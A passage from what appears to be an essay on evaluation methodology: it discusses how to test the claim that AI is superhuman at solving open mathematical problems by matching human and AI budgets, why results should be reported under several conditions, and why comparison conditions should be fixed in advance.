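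Binder makes a beyond-human claim by calling AI superhuman at solving open mathematical problems. One way to make it checkable is to give people the same budget as the AI. At 100,000 dollars a year, 300 dollars buys about six hours of a mathematician's time:

> One mathematician with the same background and tools as above has less than a 3 per cent chance of solving a problem drawn at random from Adamczewski and Bloom's 68, in six hours of work costing 300 dollars.

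In both trials, two referees would judge an ordinary written proof, because requiring Lean would mostly test whether mathematicians can write Lean. By the rule used earlier for the Riemann hypothesis, about 100 attempts without a success would establish the second claim with 95 per cent confidence, at a cost of 30,000 dollars.

The claim would almost certainly pass, because hardly anyone solves a hard open problem in an afternoon. Giving 68 mathematicians a year each, with one problem per person, would cost 6.8 million dollars. They would need only three solutions to beat GPT-6 Astra's two, and they might well find them. So Binder's claim is very probably true for equal money but uncertain if the mathematicians get a year per problem, although an AI given 100,000 dollars per problem would presumably also solve more than two.

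### Reporting several conditions

The choices of six hours, four weeks and 10 per cent are partly arbitrary, and different ones might reverse the verdict. Researchers can show whether they do by reporting the result under several choices.

Six of the 20 models in Kang and colleagues' study beat people under all four viewing conditions, and seven lost under all four, so the choice of condition doesn't change the result for those 13. The result for the other seven depends on the condition, and a reader interested in one of them has to decide whether a glimpse or a long look is closer to the use they have in mind.

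Researchers can cover some conditions without running extra experiments. If they give each mathematician a year and record the day on which each one succeeds, readers can work out the success rate for any shorter period, although people might work differently if they knew they had only a week. If the researchers also publish each person's result on each problem, readers can calculate how often at least one of five people succeeds. Tools and training are harder to vary. A mathematician who has already solved a problem with AI can't start fresh on it without AI, so researchers need a separate group of people for each set of tools.

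Three options for each of the eight conditions would give 6,561 combinations, too many to test. Researchers have to pick the few that seem most likely to change the answer, and they should do this before they see any results. Otherwise, they can keep trying conditions until the side they favour wins. McCaslin and colleagues ask companies to state what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, and whether they wrote this down in advance. None of the three company reports that Reed and colleagues examined did so in concrete terms.
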